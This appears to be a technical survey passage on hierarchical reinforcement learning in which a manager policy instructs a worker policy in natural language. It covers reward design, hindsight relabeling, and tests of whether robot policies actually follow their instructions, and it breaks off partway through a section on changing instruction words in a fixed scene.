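# Language-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning: What Managers That Instruct Workers in Words Show About Delegation

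## What does it mean for one learned policy to instruct another in words?

Language-conditioned hierarchical reinforcement learning builds an artificial agent from two trained parts, a manager and a worker, that communicate in ordinary language. The manager takes in the situation and outputs an instruction. The worker takes in that instruction and its own view of the situation, and outputs actions. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error on a numerical reward, and "hierarchical" refers to the split between deciding what to do next and doing it.

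*Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* (Hu, Gong and colleagues, 2019) describes a small strategy game, MiniRTS, in which one neural network, the manager, instructs another, the worker. Each side mines resources, puts up buildings, trains soldiers and tries to destroy the other's base. Spearmen do well against cavalry, cavalry against swordmen, and swordmen against spearmen. Suppose enemy cavalry come into view. The manager encodes the map, scores a list of 500 common instructions and picks "build a spearman". The instruction affects the game only through the worker, which has to choose an action for every unit. The barracks should train a spearman while the peasants go on mining, and if there is no barracks yet, a peasant has to build one somewhere. Both networks learned from human games, in which one instruction corresponded to roughly seven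 such actions. The worker's input also includes the last five instructions, because an order like "keep scouting" stays in force after the next one arrives.

The link between the word "spearman" and the unit has to come from training, because nothing in the design of the networks guarantees it. In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) trained a manager and a worker together to win this game, and the worker sometimes produced a swordman when the instruction was "spearman". This is a case of semantic drift, in which messages move away from their ordinary meaning.

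Papers use different names for the two parts. Jacob and colleagues call them "instructor" and "executor"; others call them "high-level policy" and "low-level policy", or "meta controller" and "skill". From here on, "manager" means the part that issues the subgoal and "worker" means the part that acts on it, whatever a paper calls them.

### Policies, goals and options

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each state of the environment. A reward is a number that the environment returns after an action, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward, usually counting later rewards slightly less than earlier ones. A goal-conditioned policy, written $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ instead of $\pi(a \mid s)$, also takes a goal $g$ as input, so the same network can behave differently in the same state. The MiniRTS worker is a goal-conditioned policy whose goal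 is a sentence.

An option packages a stretch of behaviour into a single choice. It consists of a policy to follow, a set of states in which it may start, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. Choosing among such stretches instead of single steps is called temporal abstraction. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), explains that this may reduce hundreds of primitive steps to a handful of decisions, which makes it easier to work out which decision led to success. A ready-made skill for opening doors saves a robot from relearning the motor control, but it may fail on a door that sticks and needs an unusual push.

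Klissarov and colleagues also distinguish an option from the identifier a manager uses to select it. The identifier can be an index number, a vector, a goal state, a piece of code or a phrase in natural language. The choice of identifier affects what the worker can learn. The index numbers 7 and 8 don't show how two options are related, but a network can make use of the words that "build 2 archers" and "build 2 dragons" share.

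### Feudal reinforcement learning

The idea of a manager that sets tasks and hands out rewards for them comes from *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993). Dayan and Hinton modelled their system on a fiefdom, in which each manager has absolute power over the level below it and answers to the level above.

Reward hiding is the rule that a manager rewards its worker for carrying out a command, whether or not the command was good. The worker gets its full reward for obeying a mistaken command, but nothing if it disobeys and happens to reach the overall goal. Workers can therefore become competent early, even if the system as a whole has never reached its goal.

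Information hiding is the rule that each level receives only the information it needs. A worker receives no information about its manager's task, and the manager's own superior receives none about how the manager carries out that task. Each level therefore has a smaller problem to learn.

Dayan and Hinton tried this on a maze. They divided the grid into quarters, each quarter into quarters again, and so on, with a manager for every region. A manager at a middle level has five commands: the four compass directions and "search for the goal inside this region". The command a manager receives becomes part of its own state. If the order from above is "south", it chooses among its own commands by their estimated path length to the cells that would satisfy that order. A manager updates its estimates only when the levels below did what it ordered, so it learns from what Dayan and Hinton call "the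 honest labour of sub-managers" and not from cases where they disobeyed and arrived by luck.

On a maze of 32 by 32 squares, the feudal system started out slower than ordinary Q-learning (a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state) because it wasted many moves learning which commands were possible. It then overtook Q-learning, and the same pattern appeared when the experimenters moved the goal. They had done little to tune either method and advised care in reading the curves. I think the more instructive result is that the workers also learned moves the current goal never required, such as crossing from one quarter of the maze to another. The drawback is that each worker has to learn every task its manager might set, including pointless ones, so the method suits environments where the tasks change.

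Reward hiding has a close parallel in MiniRTS. Hu and colleagues collected games in which one person wrote instructions and another controlled the units. They told the second player to complete the current instruction rather than try to win, and the first player could issue a warning if the second strayed. The worker network imitated these second players, so it learned from examples of obedience. The parallel with information hiding is weaker, since both players saw the same parts of the map.

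The alternative to reward hiding is a shared reward, where both levels learn from the success of the overall task. Jacob and colleagues gave both manager and worker 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or draw, so a worker that responds to "spearman" with a stronger unit still gets credit if they win. Jameson's 1992 pole-balancing system, which Dayan and Hinton mention, had the same difficulty because both levels received the same reward from the world. Jameson gave the lower level an added objective of keeping its predictions of future reward dependent on the upper level's output.

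For Dayan and Hinton, the meaning of a command to a worker is how it influences the worker's choices after learning. The command need not mean anything to the worker at the start. But in their maze, "South" also got its meaning from a person, who had specified what counted as going south. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore note in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* that the designers of a feudal system establish the commands, and the reward function for each, before learning begins.

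### The command as a vector

FeUdal Networks, a system from Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, removed that fixed list of commands. The manager converts what is on the screen of a video game into a latent state $s_t$, a vector in a space that it learns for itself. It then outputs a goal $g_t$, a vector of length one that stands for a direction in that space. A subgoal of this kind, with no meaning fixed outside the system, is a latent goal. The worker earns an internal reward for moving the latent state in the commanded direction:

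$$r^I_t = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} d_{\cos}\left(s_t - s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i}\right), \qquad d_{\cos}(x,y) = \frac{x^{\top}y}{|x|\,|y|}$$

The reward measures how closely the latent state has moved in the directions set by the goals from the last $c$ steps (ten in the experiments). For each of those steps, it takes the cosine between the goal issued then and the change in the latent state since, and it averages the results. The cosine is 1 if the two directions agree, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In a two-dimensional space with a goal of (1, 0), changes of (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both score 0.6 because only direction counts. Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions over destinations because a worker can more reliably shift the state in a given direction than reach an arbitrary point.

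The manager learns from the game's reward. When a stretch of play turns out better than expected, the update turns the goal towards the direction in which the state moved. Vezhnevets and colleagues let no gradient (the signal that adjusts a network's parameters) pass from the worker's actions back into the manager's goals. They did this because, they argue, ordinary end-to-end training would reduce the goals to internal variables with no semantic meaning.

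"FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning" also relaxes reward hiding. Its worker maximizes $R_t + \alpha R^I_t$, the game's return plus a weighted return for following goals, so it has some incentive to disobey when that would raise the game's return. To keep the goals relevant, the paper combines them with the worker's output through a linear map without a constant term, so the worker can't replace the manager's input with a fixed value of its own. This guarantees that the goals influence the worker, but not that the worker follows them.

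People can interpret the goal vectors to some extent. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, Vezhnevets and colleagues searched for the later frames that best matched each goal and found recognizable waypoints in the first room. They needed the search because nobody can interpret a goal vector just by reading its numbers. The space that defines the vector's direction also changes while the manager learns.

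### The command as words

The language branch began with named steps whose names the learner treated as arbitrary labels. In *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (2016), Andreas, Klein and Levine had people annotate each task with a sequence of named steps. "Make planks" and "make sticks", for example, both start with "get wood". The learner trains one small policy per name and is rewarded only for finishing the task. It receives no information about what the names mean, so "get wood" could as well have been "step 4". In *Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Oh, Singh and colleagues built a manager that reads a list of simple written instructions, such as "Pick up 3 pig", but passes its worker a pair of symbols, [Pick up, Pig], instead of words.

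In *Hierarchical and Interpretable Skill Acquisition in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Xiong and Socher, 2017), a higher-level policy gave a lower-level one two-word instructions, each naming a skill and an object. The agent learned 24 tasks in a Minecraft world in four stages (find, get, put and stack, each with six colours of block), and the policy from each stage became the worker for the next. To stack two blue blocks, the top policy could issue "Get blue", then "Find blue", then "Put blue". It could also act directly when no existing skill would work.

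In the same year, *Learning with Latent Language* (2017), by Andreas, Klein and Levine, introduced a system that learns a new concept or behaviour by searching over whole sentences for the description that makes an already trained interpreter of language perform best. HAL (2019) and MiniRTS followed. Jacob and colleagues group most of this work under the name "latent language policies", though the name fits loosely where the workers never receive a sentence. Later systems include *HERAKLES* (2025), in which Carta, Gaven and colleagues train a language model as manager alongside a small worker network.

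### Three kinds of message

Another kind of delegation, language-model orchestration, has become common since capable language models arrived. One language model (the orchestrator) divides a task and prompts other models to do the parts. People usually design the workflow by hand, but some orchestrators learn it. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model, the Conductor, to write subtasks for larger models, such as GPT-5, whose parameters stayed fixed. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a successor. For a programming problem, the Conductor might ask one model to devise an algorithm and another to implement it in Python. It also decides which earlier answers each worker sees, so information hiding appears here too, as the manager's choice.

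The table sets one example of each arrangement side by side.

| | Latent goals: FeUdal Networks | Instructions to a trained worker: MiniRTS | Orchestration: the Conductor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | A direction in a learned space | A short sentence | A written subtask, with a choice of worker and of earlier answers to show it |
| Who learns | Manager and worker together | Manager and worker, first from human play and then, in later work, jointly by reinforcement | The manager only |
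| Reward | Manager: game reward. Worker: game reward plus a bonus for following the goal | None during imitation; afterwards a shared reward for winning | 1 for a correct final answer, 0.5 for a wrong one, 0 for an unusable format |
| What fixes the meaning | The cosine reward, inside a space that keeps changing | Human examples, as far as later training preserves them | The workers' earlier training on human text |

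The designs differ most in the last row. A goal vector has only the functional meaning that Dayan and Hinton described, namely its effect on the worker. "Build a spearman" also has an ordinary meaning, which any English speaker can state without inspecting the network. If the instruction leads the worker to build something else, an observer can detect the mismatch by comparing the sentence with the unit that leaves the barracks.

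Orchestration has both kinds of meaning too, but training the Conductor can change only which prompts it writes, not how GPT-5 responds to a given prompt. Joint training in MiniRTS can change both which sentence the manager chooses and how the worker responds to it, and the reward for winning does not depend on whether they stay close to English.

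## How are the manager and the worker trained?

When a manager and a worker both start untrained, each makes it harder for the other to learn. The manager has to learn which instructions help, but their effects change as the worker learns. Meanwhile, the worker has to learn what each instruction means from an untrained manager that chooses instructions more or less at random. Designers can avoid this problem by training the worker first and then training a manager to use it.

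Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019) introduced HAL (Hierarchical Abstraction with Language) in *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They built it for a simulated surface with five coloured balls. At each step the worker pushes one ball in one of eight directions, which makes 40 possible actions. An instruction describes where one ball should be relative to another, such as "red ball to the right of purple ball". The instructions are actually phrased as questions, such as "There is a green sphere; are there any rubber cyan balls behind it?", and the worker has to arrange the balls so that the answer is yes.

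### Reward for following the instruction

HAL relies on two programs inside the simulator. The checker, $\Psi(s, g)$, takes a state $s$ and an instruction $g$ and returns 1 if the state satisfies the instruction and 0 if it doesn't. The describer, $\Omega(s)$, supplies statements about the scene, which the checker can sort into true and false ones. Both programs use a record of each ball's neighbours to the left, to the right, in front and behind. One ball counts as behind another if it lies within a set distance of it and within a set angle of the "behind" direction. So the programmers fixed the meaning of "behind" in advance, as Dayan and Hinton did with "south" in their maze.

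The worker's reward comes from the checker:

$$R(s_t, s_{t+1}, g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Psi(s_t, g) = 0 \text{ and } \Psi(s_{t+1}, g) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The worker receives a reward of 1 only when its own push turns the statement from false to true, so it receives nothing if the statement was already true.

This is reward hiding with instructions given in words. The formula has no term for the manager's task, so a push that brings the red ball to the right of the purple one earns a reward of 1 even if it spoils an arrangement that was nearly complete. HAL has no manager at this stage, so the training program picks a random instruction that isn't currently satisfied, gives the worker ten steps to fulfil it, and then picks another.

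The version that works from camera images has 800 possible actions. To help the worker explore them, Jiang and colleagues added a reward of 0.25 for moving any object far enough, regardless of the instruction.

### Learning from instructions that nobody gave

An untrained worker almost never fulfils its instruction, so nearly all its early rewards are zero. If the goal were a set of coordinates, a designer could give partial credit for getting closer, but sentences have no such measure of distance. For example, "red ball to the left of blue ball" and "red ball to the right of blue ball" differ by one word but describe opposite arrangements.

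Hindsight instruction relabeling avoids this problem by changing the instruction after the worker has acted. It adapts hindsight experience replay, a method for numerical goals that treats a state the agent happened to reach as if it had been the goal.

Suppose the instruction is "red ball to the right of purple ball" and the worker makes three pushes. The first two make no new statement true. The third sends the cyan ball behind the green one. The worker has failed at its instruction, but it has shown how to fulfil a different one. HAL keeps past steps in a replay buffer, a store from which the network learns repeatedly, and it can now add copies of those steps with the other instruction attached:

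| Step in the buffer | Instruction attached to it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Third push | Red ball to the right of purple ball | 0 |
| Third push | Cyan ball behind green ball | 1 |
| First push | Red ball to the right of purple ball | 0 |
| First push | Cyan ball behind green ball | 0.81 |

The third push gets the full reward because it made the statement true. The first push came two steps earlier, and HAL multiplies the reward by 0.9 for each step of delay. For each step, HAL draws up to four such statements from later in the same episode. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the discounted reward is usually not the true expected return, but they found it a good enough signal.

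This method works because Q-learning can learn about one instruction from actions that the worker chose while following another. In tests, the worker did much worse without it. The method also makes the worker's understanding depend entirely on the two programs. If the describer swapped "behind" and "in front of", the worker would learn the reversed meanings just as readily.

### A manager with a fixed list of sentences

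Once the worker is competent, HAL trains a manager on top of it without changing the worker any further. The manager is also a Q-learner, and each of its actions is a whole sentence. It chooses from a list of 80 sentences, or 240 in a more varied environment with cubes and cylinders. The worker then follows the chosen sentence for five steps, which count as a single step for the manager. The manager adjusts its estimate of the sentence's value towards

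$$R + \gamma \max_{g'} Q(s', g')$$

where $s'$ is the state after the worker's five pushes, $g'$ ranges over the sentences available next, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. HAL uses Double DQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning in which one copy of the network picks the best next action and another estimates its value, to avoid overestimates.

The manager's reward $R$ is −10 while any requirement of the task is unmet, and 0 once all are met. A manager that never finishes receives a discounted total of −100, while one whose third sentence completes the task receives −10 and then a discounted −9, for a total of −19. The manager has only this difference to learn from, because meeting nine requirements out of ten earns the same −10 as meeting none.

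The three standard tasks all use the five balls:

- In object arrangement, ten statements have to be true at once. Several of the ten repeat one another (purple to the left of cyan appears twice, and once more as cyan to the right of purple), so they come to six different relations.
- In object ordering, the balls have to lie from left to right as cyan, purple, green, blue and red.
- In object sorting, four balls have to surround a fifth and stay close to it.

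The more varied environment draws five objects from 15 combinations of colour and shape, which gives 3,003 possible sets. The manager has to put the five objects in order by colour, by shape, or by both.

Jiang and colleagues compared HAL with three other learners on the three standard tasks. HIRO is a hierarchical method whose manager sets target states as vectors. Option-Critic uses only the task reward to learn a set of options and how to choose among them. Flat Double DQN chooses pushes directly. HAL solved all three tasks, even when its step count included the worker's training. Flat Double DQN solved two, and neither HIRO nor Option-Critic learned a reasonable policy for any of them. When the learners received only images, HAL still solved all three and flat Double DQN made no progress. On the varied tasks, HAL's manager could not learn from images, so it received exact positions, colours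 and shapes while the worker still used images. Those runs had not converged when the experiment ended.

The comparison is weaker evidence about language than it seems, because HAL had a program that could check any statement about the scene. HIRO's goals were ten coordinates, and Option-Critic had to learn its 8, 16 or 32 options with no outside help. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), one referee called the checker a very strong assumption, objected that the baselines lacked its information, and credited most of the gain to relabeling.

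Two of HAL's own results support that referee. Jiang and colleagues found that random pushes almost never reached a rewarded state, while random instructions to the trained worker reached one far more often. A competent worker makes it easier for any manager to find rewards, and a worker with numbered skills might have done the same. In the crafting game from Andreas, Klein and Levine's work on policy sketches, HAL also learned from fewer steps than policy sketches did. Each named skill had its own network in that experiment, so the words could not have helped the worker. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gain to relabeling and to learning from stored experience. Their tests of the worker alone, which compared sentences with other encodings of the same instructions, are better evidence for language.

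The manager's network learns a separate value for each of the 80 sentences, so it can't use similarities between them, such as two sentences both mentioning the red ball. All three NeurIPS referees raised this limitation in some form, and the paper's appendix concedes it.

### Getting the manager to write its own sentences

Jiang and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, a manager that composes its instructions. Their vocabulary had only 50 words, but those words can form about $10^{17}$ ten-word sequences, almost all of them nonsense. A manager that learns by trial and error would spend nearly all its time on instructions the worker can't use.

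They therefore trained a separate generator that turns ten numbers into a sentence. Six of the numbers were meant to control the content, and four supplied random variation. One network scored whether the output looked like a real instruction, and another predicted the six numbers from the sentence, which pushed the generator to make each of the six affect the sentence. The manager then had to choose only ten numbers.

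On the colour-ordering task, this manager did about as well as one that picked from the fixed list. The fixed-list manager was weaker than the one in the main experiments, because it sampled its stored experience uniformly instead of favouring the more informative steps. Jiang and colleagues suspected that the generator limited the manager that used it. The generator tended to drop modes, meaning that it stopped producing some kinds of sentence altogether, so the manager couldn't issue them as instructions.

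In *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals*, Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues (2023) trained a manager to write free text by showing it examples of what people say. They recorded pairs of players in a three-dimensional game. One player, the Setter, watched and typed instructions into a chat window, while the other, the Solver, controlled the only character.

In all four tasks, the goal was to reach a golden apple behind a gate. A gate opened when the character placed a key, an object of the right colour, on its sensor. The objects lay on a different level from the gates, so the character couldn't just try each one and had to look at the sensors first. In the two easy tasks, the only key lay in front of the character at the start. The two hard tasks had other objects scattered around as distractors. In one of them, both gates had an apple behind them, but the character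 could open only one with the objects available.

The worker learned from the human Solvers by behavioural cloning, adjusting its network to make their recorded actions more probable. Its training data covered a wide range of language tasks in similar environments. Ahuja and colleagues then froze it. The worker never received any reward, either for obedience or for apples. It follows instructions because the people it copied followed them. The MiniRTS worker followed instructions for the same reason after its first stage of training.

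The manager issues a new instruction every eight steps and learns from a sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = w_{BC}\,\mathcal{L}_{BC} + w_{RL}\,\mathcal{L}_{RL}$$

The imitation loss $\mathcal{L}_{BC}$ is low when the manager gives high probability to the words that the human Setter used in the same situation. The reinforcement loss $\mathcal{L}_{RL}$ makes an instruction more probable if the reward that followed it was higher than the manager had estimated, and less probable if it was lower. The weights $w_{BC}$ and $w_{RL}$ set how much each loss counts in training.

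With either the imitation loss or the reinforcement loss alone, the manager learned none of the four tasks in the time allowed. With both at comparable weight, it learned all four. When Ahuja and colleagues skewed the weights by a factor of 1,000 in either direction, the manager still did reasonably well on the easy tasks but failed on the hard ones. (The two losses are on different scales, so the exact ratio means little.) The paper doesn't explain why neither loss works alone, but the reasons seem fairly clear. Without imitation, the manager has to search the same huge space of word strings that caused problems for HAL. Without reinforcement, it learns to give the instructions a person would give another person, which the cloned worker probably follows less well than a person would.

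Ahuja and colleagues' comparison with a flat agent is cleaner than HAL's because they gave the flat agent the same human data and also trained it to predict the Setter's instructions as a side task. The flat agent learned the easy tasks but not the hard ones, so the hierarchy's benefit can't come from the language data alone. However, the hierarchical agent also started with a worker that had already learned to move about.

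### Instructions that make up for the worker's mistakes

Ahuja and colleagues looked at the instructions their manager wrote in 80 recorded episodes. The hard tasks needed more instructions, and more varied ones. "Drop it" was noticeably more frequent in these tasks, and they suggest the manager was correcting a worker that had picked up the wrong thing. "Move back" and "Move forward" were also more common, possibly because the character had to walk around to see the sensors.

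The manager could plausibly be saying "Drop it" to correct the worker for picking up the wrong object, but the counts aren't enough to show this. In a room full of distractors, the manager could also have asked for the wrong object and then changed its instruction. Distinguishing the two would require checking each "Drop it" against the instruction before it and the object in the character's hand.

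*SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025), a later system, gives firmer evidence that managers adapt to their workers. It uses TextCraft, a simplified, text-only version of Minecraft in which the player receives a list of recipes and must craft a target item. Its manager writes messages that name items and quantities the inventory should contain, such as "red dye (1)", rather than full sentences.

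GPT-5, a large language model, was used only at the beginning. It looked at example games and wrote two short programs, one that splits a game into subgoals and one that checks whether the inventory meets a subgoal. The manager and worker were small networks, with 11 million parameters in total. The worker first imitated the example games. It then practised in a simulator and learned from the attempts that passed the check, with more weight on short ones. The manager went through the same two stages, but only getting the final item counted as success.

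In one sample game, the target was red wool. The manager's first subgoal was red dye. The worker collected two pieces of string, which the subgoal didn't require, then fetched a beetroot and made the dye from it. The next subgoal was red dye and white wool together, and the last was red wool.

The full system made the target item in 56% of games. ADaPT, an earlier system that uses GPT-3.5 throughout the game, succeeded in 52%, or 58% with the stronger GPT-4o. A comparison concerning the manager's second stage of training is more revealing. Lu and colleagues tried a version with more readable, hand-designed subgoals, which succeeded in 58% of games. When they removed the manager and gave the worker a fixed list of such subgoals from a successful game, success fell to 24%, slightly below the 28% of an agent with no subgoals.

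A perfect worker could have completed every subgoal on the fixed list in order, but an imperfect worker's chance of finishing falls with each added subgoal. A worker that completes each subgoal 90% of the time completes five in a row about 59% of the time, and at 80% this drops to about 33%. The fixed list offered no way to recover from a failure. The trained manager got no reward for requests the worker failed to fulfil, and it gradually shifted towards ones the worker could manage. This training changes what the manager asks for but not how the worker interprets each request.

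Lu and colleagues also replaced a quarter of the item names in the subgoals with other item names, keeping the same replacements through training and testing. Success on the final task dropped to 9%, far below that of the agent without subgoals. They conclude that misaligned subgoals mislead the agent, which seems right, but the result doesn't show that the ordinary names are necessary. The checking program still used the ordinary meaning of every name, so the worker was copying games in which it made one item while the check required another. If the check had used the same replacements, the new names might have worked as a code.

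### Training both at once

HAL and Ahuja's system keep the worker fixed while the manager learns, and SCOPE trains its manager on a worker that has finished learning. The drawback is that the worker's skills stop growing. HERAKLES, from Carta and colleagues, trains the manager and worker together in Crafter, a two-dimensional Minecraft-like game. The game has 17 goals that build on one another. For example, the player needs wood and a table to make a wooden pickaxe.

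The manager is Mistral 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. It chooses from a list of subgoals supplied by the system, and the probabilities it assigns to those phrases determine the choice. At the start, the list contains only basic actions such as "move left". A separate network estimates how likely the worker is to achieve each goal from the current situation, and the higher the estimate, the more likely the goal is to appear on the list. Each goal also has a small minimum probability of appearing, so a goal isn't kept off the list forever just because the worker never practised it.

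The worker, which has about two million parameters, learns from two kinds of record. The first contains its attempts at individual subgoals, with a reward of 1 if it achieved the subgoal that the manager named. The second contains whole games, each labelled with the overall goal. For example, if the task was "place table" and the manager called "collect wood" along the way, the step in which the worker chops a tree counts towards "collect wood" in the first record and "place table" in the second. Over time the worker learns to place a table from a single instruction, which the manager can use as one step in a longer plan. Carta and colleagues call this compilation.

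In both records, the reward depends on achieving the goal in the label, so the worker gets no reward for placing a table under the label "collect wood". HERAKLES thus trains both levels at once while keeping something close to reward hiding. It also penalizes the manager for moving too far from the original language model's probabilities. Carta and colleagues included this penalty so that the manager could still adapt as new skills appeared.

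After 250,000 steps HERAKLES scored 39.1, on a kind of geometric average of success rates across the goals. BOSS, which chains skills under a language model that doesn't learn, scored 27.6. The same language model choosing basic actions without a worker scored 23.6, and FeUdal Networks scored 7.8. HERAKLES was slower at first on simple goals, and the language model without a worker still succeeded more often at making a wooden pickaxe (75% against 47%). The wide gap between HERAKLES and FeUdal Networks doesn't isolate the effect of using words instead of vectors, because HERAKLES also had a pretrained language model as its manager.

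*RMTL* (2026) describes a compromise for a robot that picks up and places objects. The manager chooses among three phases (approach, align and grasp) every three steps. It starts by imitating a rule-based switcher and then learns from reward. The worker, already partly trained by then, stays frozen for the first 50,000 steps so that the manager has something stable to learn from, then resumes learning at a slower rate.

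The worker's reward comes from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, which scores the scene against a short prompt for the current phase. This too is reward hiding, because prompts for the other phases don't affect the reward. The worker receives only a code for the phase, not the prompt.

### A worker with no reward for obedience

Zhang, Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Select-to-Act*, trained both levels together and gave the worker no incentive to obey. Their game, RTFM (Read to Fight Monsters), places a player, monsters and useful items on a grid and supplies a document with hints on how to win. The manager picks one sentence from the document every ten steps, and the worker receives that sentence as a vector along with its view of the game. The worker then maximizes

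$$\sum_t \gamma^t \left( r_t + 0.1\,\hat{r}_t \right)$$

where $r_t$ is the game's reward and $\hat{r}_t$ is a learned prediction of it, which gives the worker some guidance in the long stretches when the game's reward is zero. Neither term mentions the instruction. Zhang and colleagues tried giving the prediction network the instruction as an extra input, and it brought no improvement. The worker will use a sentence if the sentence helps it win, and it can safely ignore one that doesn't.

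The manager, in contrast, does have a reason to care about the match between words and behaviour. For each sentence it earns the predicted reward over the next ten steps plus a small bonus:

$$\hat{R}_k + 0.01 \cos(u_k, z_k)$$

Here $z_k$ is the vector for the chosen sentence and $u_k$ is the average vector for the states that followed. FeUdal Networks used the same cosine measure to reward the worker, but this bonus goes to the manager, which learns to choose sentences that fit what the worker does. The networks that produce both vectors are still learning, so a high cosine is weak evidence that the worker did what the sentence says.

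Win rates fell when Zhang and colleagues removed the bonus or made its weight too large. With one monster and simple language, the system won 99% of games. With two monsters, natural wording and shuffled sentences, it won 29%. Reader, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, won 24%, and a planner with access to the true simulator won 83%. Changing the manager's sentence at every step was clearly worse than holding it for 5 to 20 steps. None of these tests replaced the chosen sentence with a different one, so they don't show how much of its meaning the worker uses.

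The table sets out what each system rewards, and whether the worker gains anything by doing as it is told.

| System | How the worker learns | How the manager learns | Worker during the manager's training | Reward for obeying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues: HAL | Q-learning on the checker's verdict, with relabeled instructions | Q-learning on completion of the task | Fixed | Yes |
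| Ahuja and colleagues | Imitation of human Solvers | Imitation of human Setters plus the game's reward | Frozen | No reward at all; it copies people who obeyed |
| Lu and colleagues: SCOPE | Imitation, then practice on subgoals that a program checks | Imitation, then practice on the final item | Already trained | Yes |
| Carta and colleagues: HERAKLES | Reward for the goal in the label, from single subgoals and whole games | Reward for the overall goal, with a penalty for leaving the original model | Learning | Yes |
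| *RMTL* | A vision-language model's score for the current phase | Imitation of a rule, then reward over each segment | Frozen for 50,000 steps, then learning slowly | Yes, though it receives a code and no words |
| Zhang and colleagues: *Select-to-Act* | The game's reward plus a prediction of it | Predicted reward plus a bonus for sentences that match the behaviour | Learning | No |

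## Do the words control what the worker does?

So far, the main evidence that workers follow instructions is that the manager and worker succeed together. That evidence is weak if the worker could have guessed what to do from the scene. Researchers have tested for this most thoroughly in vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies that map camera images and an instruction to movements. A VLA does a worker's job, but in these tests the instructions come from a benchmark or a person instead of a trained manager.

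### Where the words get their meaning

Grounding is the link between an instruction's words and the objects, states and actions they refer to. A worker can get it from a checker, from human demonstrations or from a pretrained encoder, and many workers combine these sources.

A checker like HAL's rewards the worker when the instructed state comes about, so a worker that earns a high reward does bring about those states, at least as the checker defines them and in situations like those in training. However, the worker needs the words only if the same scene can come with different instructions. This was true in HAL, where instructions were random and one arrangement of balls could come with many different sentences.

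But someone has to write the checker. Xu, Wang and Wu point out in *Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that most work of this kind has therefore kept to simple navigation tasks and template sentences such as "go to the red box next to the blue wall". A rule that decides whether a player has obeyed "attack" is much harder to write. In *From Language to Goals* (2019), Fu, Korattikara and colleagues instead learned the reward function from demonstrations. This reward function transferred to new environments better than a policy trained directly on the instructions.

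Human demonstrations cover a wider range of language. Hu and colleagues collected about 76,000 instructions, more than 50,000 of them distinct, from 5,392 games of MiniRTS. A worker that imitates these games learns to do what people did with similar instructions in similar situations, including their mistakes. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a player told to "attack" attacks an enemy at full health when another is nearly dead. As Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026) point out in *CounterAlign*, demonstrations also do not show which actions would have been wrong for a given instruction.

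A pretrained encoder learns to connect words with images from captioned pictures before the worker is trained on robot data. It can already tell ketchup from milk, so the worker may cope with objects that aren't named in its robot data. But the worker still has to learn from that data to move the gripper to the milk when the instruction contains the word "milk".

### Succeeding without following

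Suppose that during training, one kitchen scene always came with the instruction to pick up the alphabet soup. A worker could learn to pick up the soup whenever it sees that kitchen, and it would score perfectly on a test that used the same pairing. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, express the problem with Bayes' rule:

$$P(a \mid o, l) \propto P(a \mid o)\; P(l \mid a, o)$$

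Here $a$ is the action, $o$ is what the robot observes and $l$ is the instruction. The first factor is how likely the action is given the scene alone, and the second is how well the instruction fits that action. If the scene alone gives the soup a probability of 0.99 and the tomato sauce 0.01, the second factor must be more than 99 times as large for the sauce as for the soup to change the choice.

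Fang and colleagues removed the instruction from three VLAs on LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm handles household objects. Average success fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for $\pi_{0.5}$, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for its predecessor $\pi_0$. In the part of LIBERO called Goal, where the scene stays the same and the tasks differ mainly in their instructions, none of the three exceeded about 10% success without words, which suggests that these models do use the instruction when their training made it necessary.

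$\pi_0$'s steep fall may also be partly due to an empty instruction being an unfamiliar input. *LangForce* (2026) avoids this problem by training a model without instructions from the start. It reports that this model completed 44.6% of attempts across 24 tasks in the RoboCasa benchmark, compared with 47.8% for a model given instructions in both training and testing. Repetitive training data may explain why words add so little. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit in which fewer than 2% of the instructions in VLA training datasets were linguistically unique.

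Tests that reword the instruction seem to give contradictory results. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, found that rewording reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success by only 15.6 percentage points, and they concluded from further tests that VLAs tend to ignore language. But *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) cites another test suite, LIBERO-Para, where paraphrases reduced the success of seven VLAs by 22 to 52 points. The drops are probably larger because LIBERO-Para uses the Goal tasks, where a worker can't tell from the scene which task it has been given. Rewording can't show that a worker follows instructions, because it wouldn't affect a worker that ignores them completely.

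### Changing the words in a fixed scene

A better test keeps the scene the same and asks for something else in it. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four robot policies in *Encoded but Not in Control*. Two were VLAs, $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7, and two were world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. In one test, they replaced "ketchup" with "milk" in the instruction "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". The milk was visible and within reach, and it appeared in the training data.

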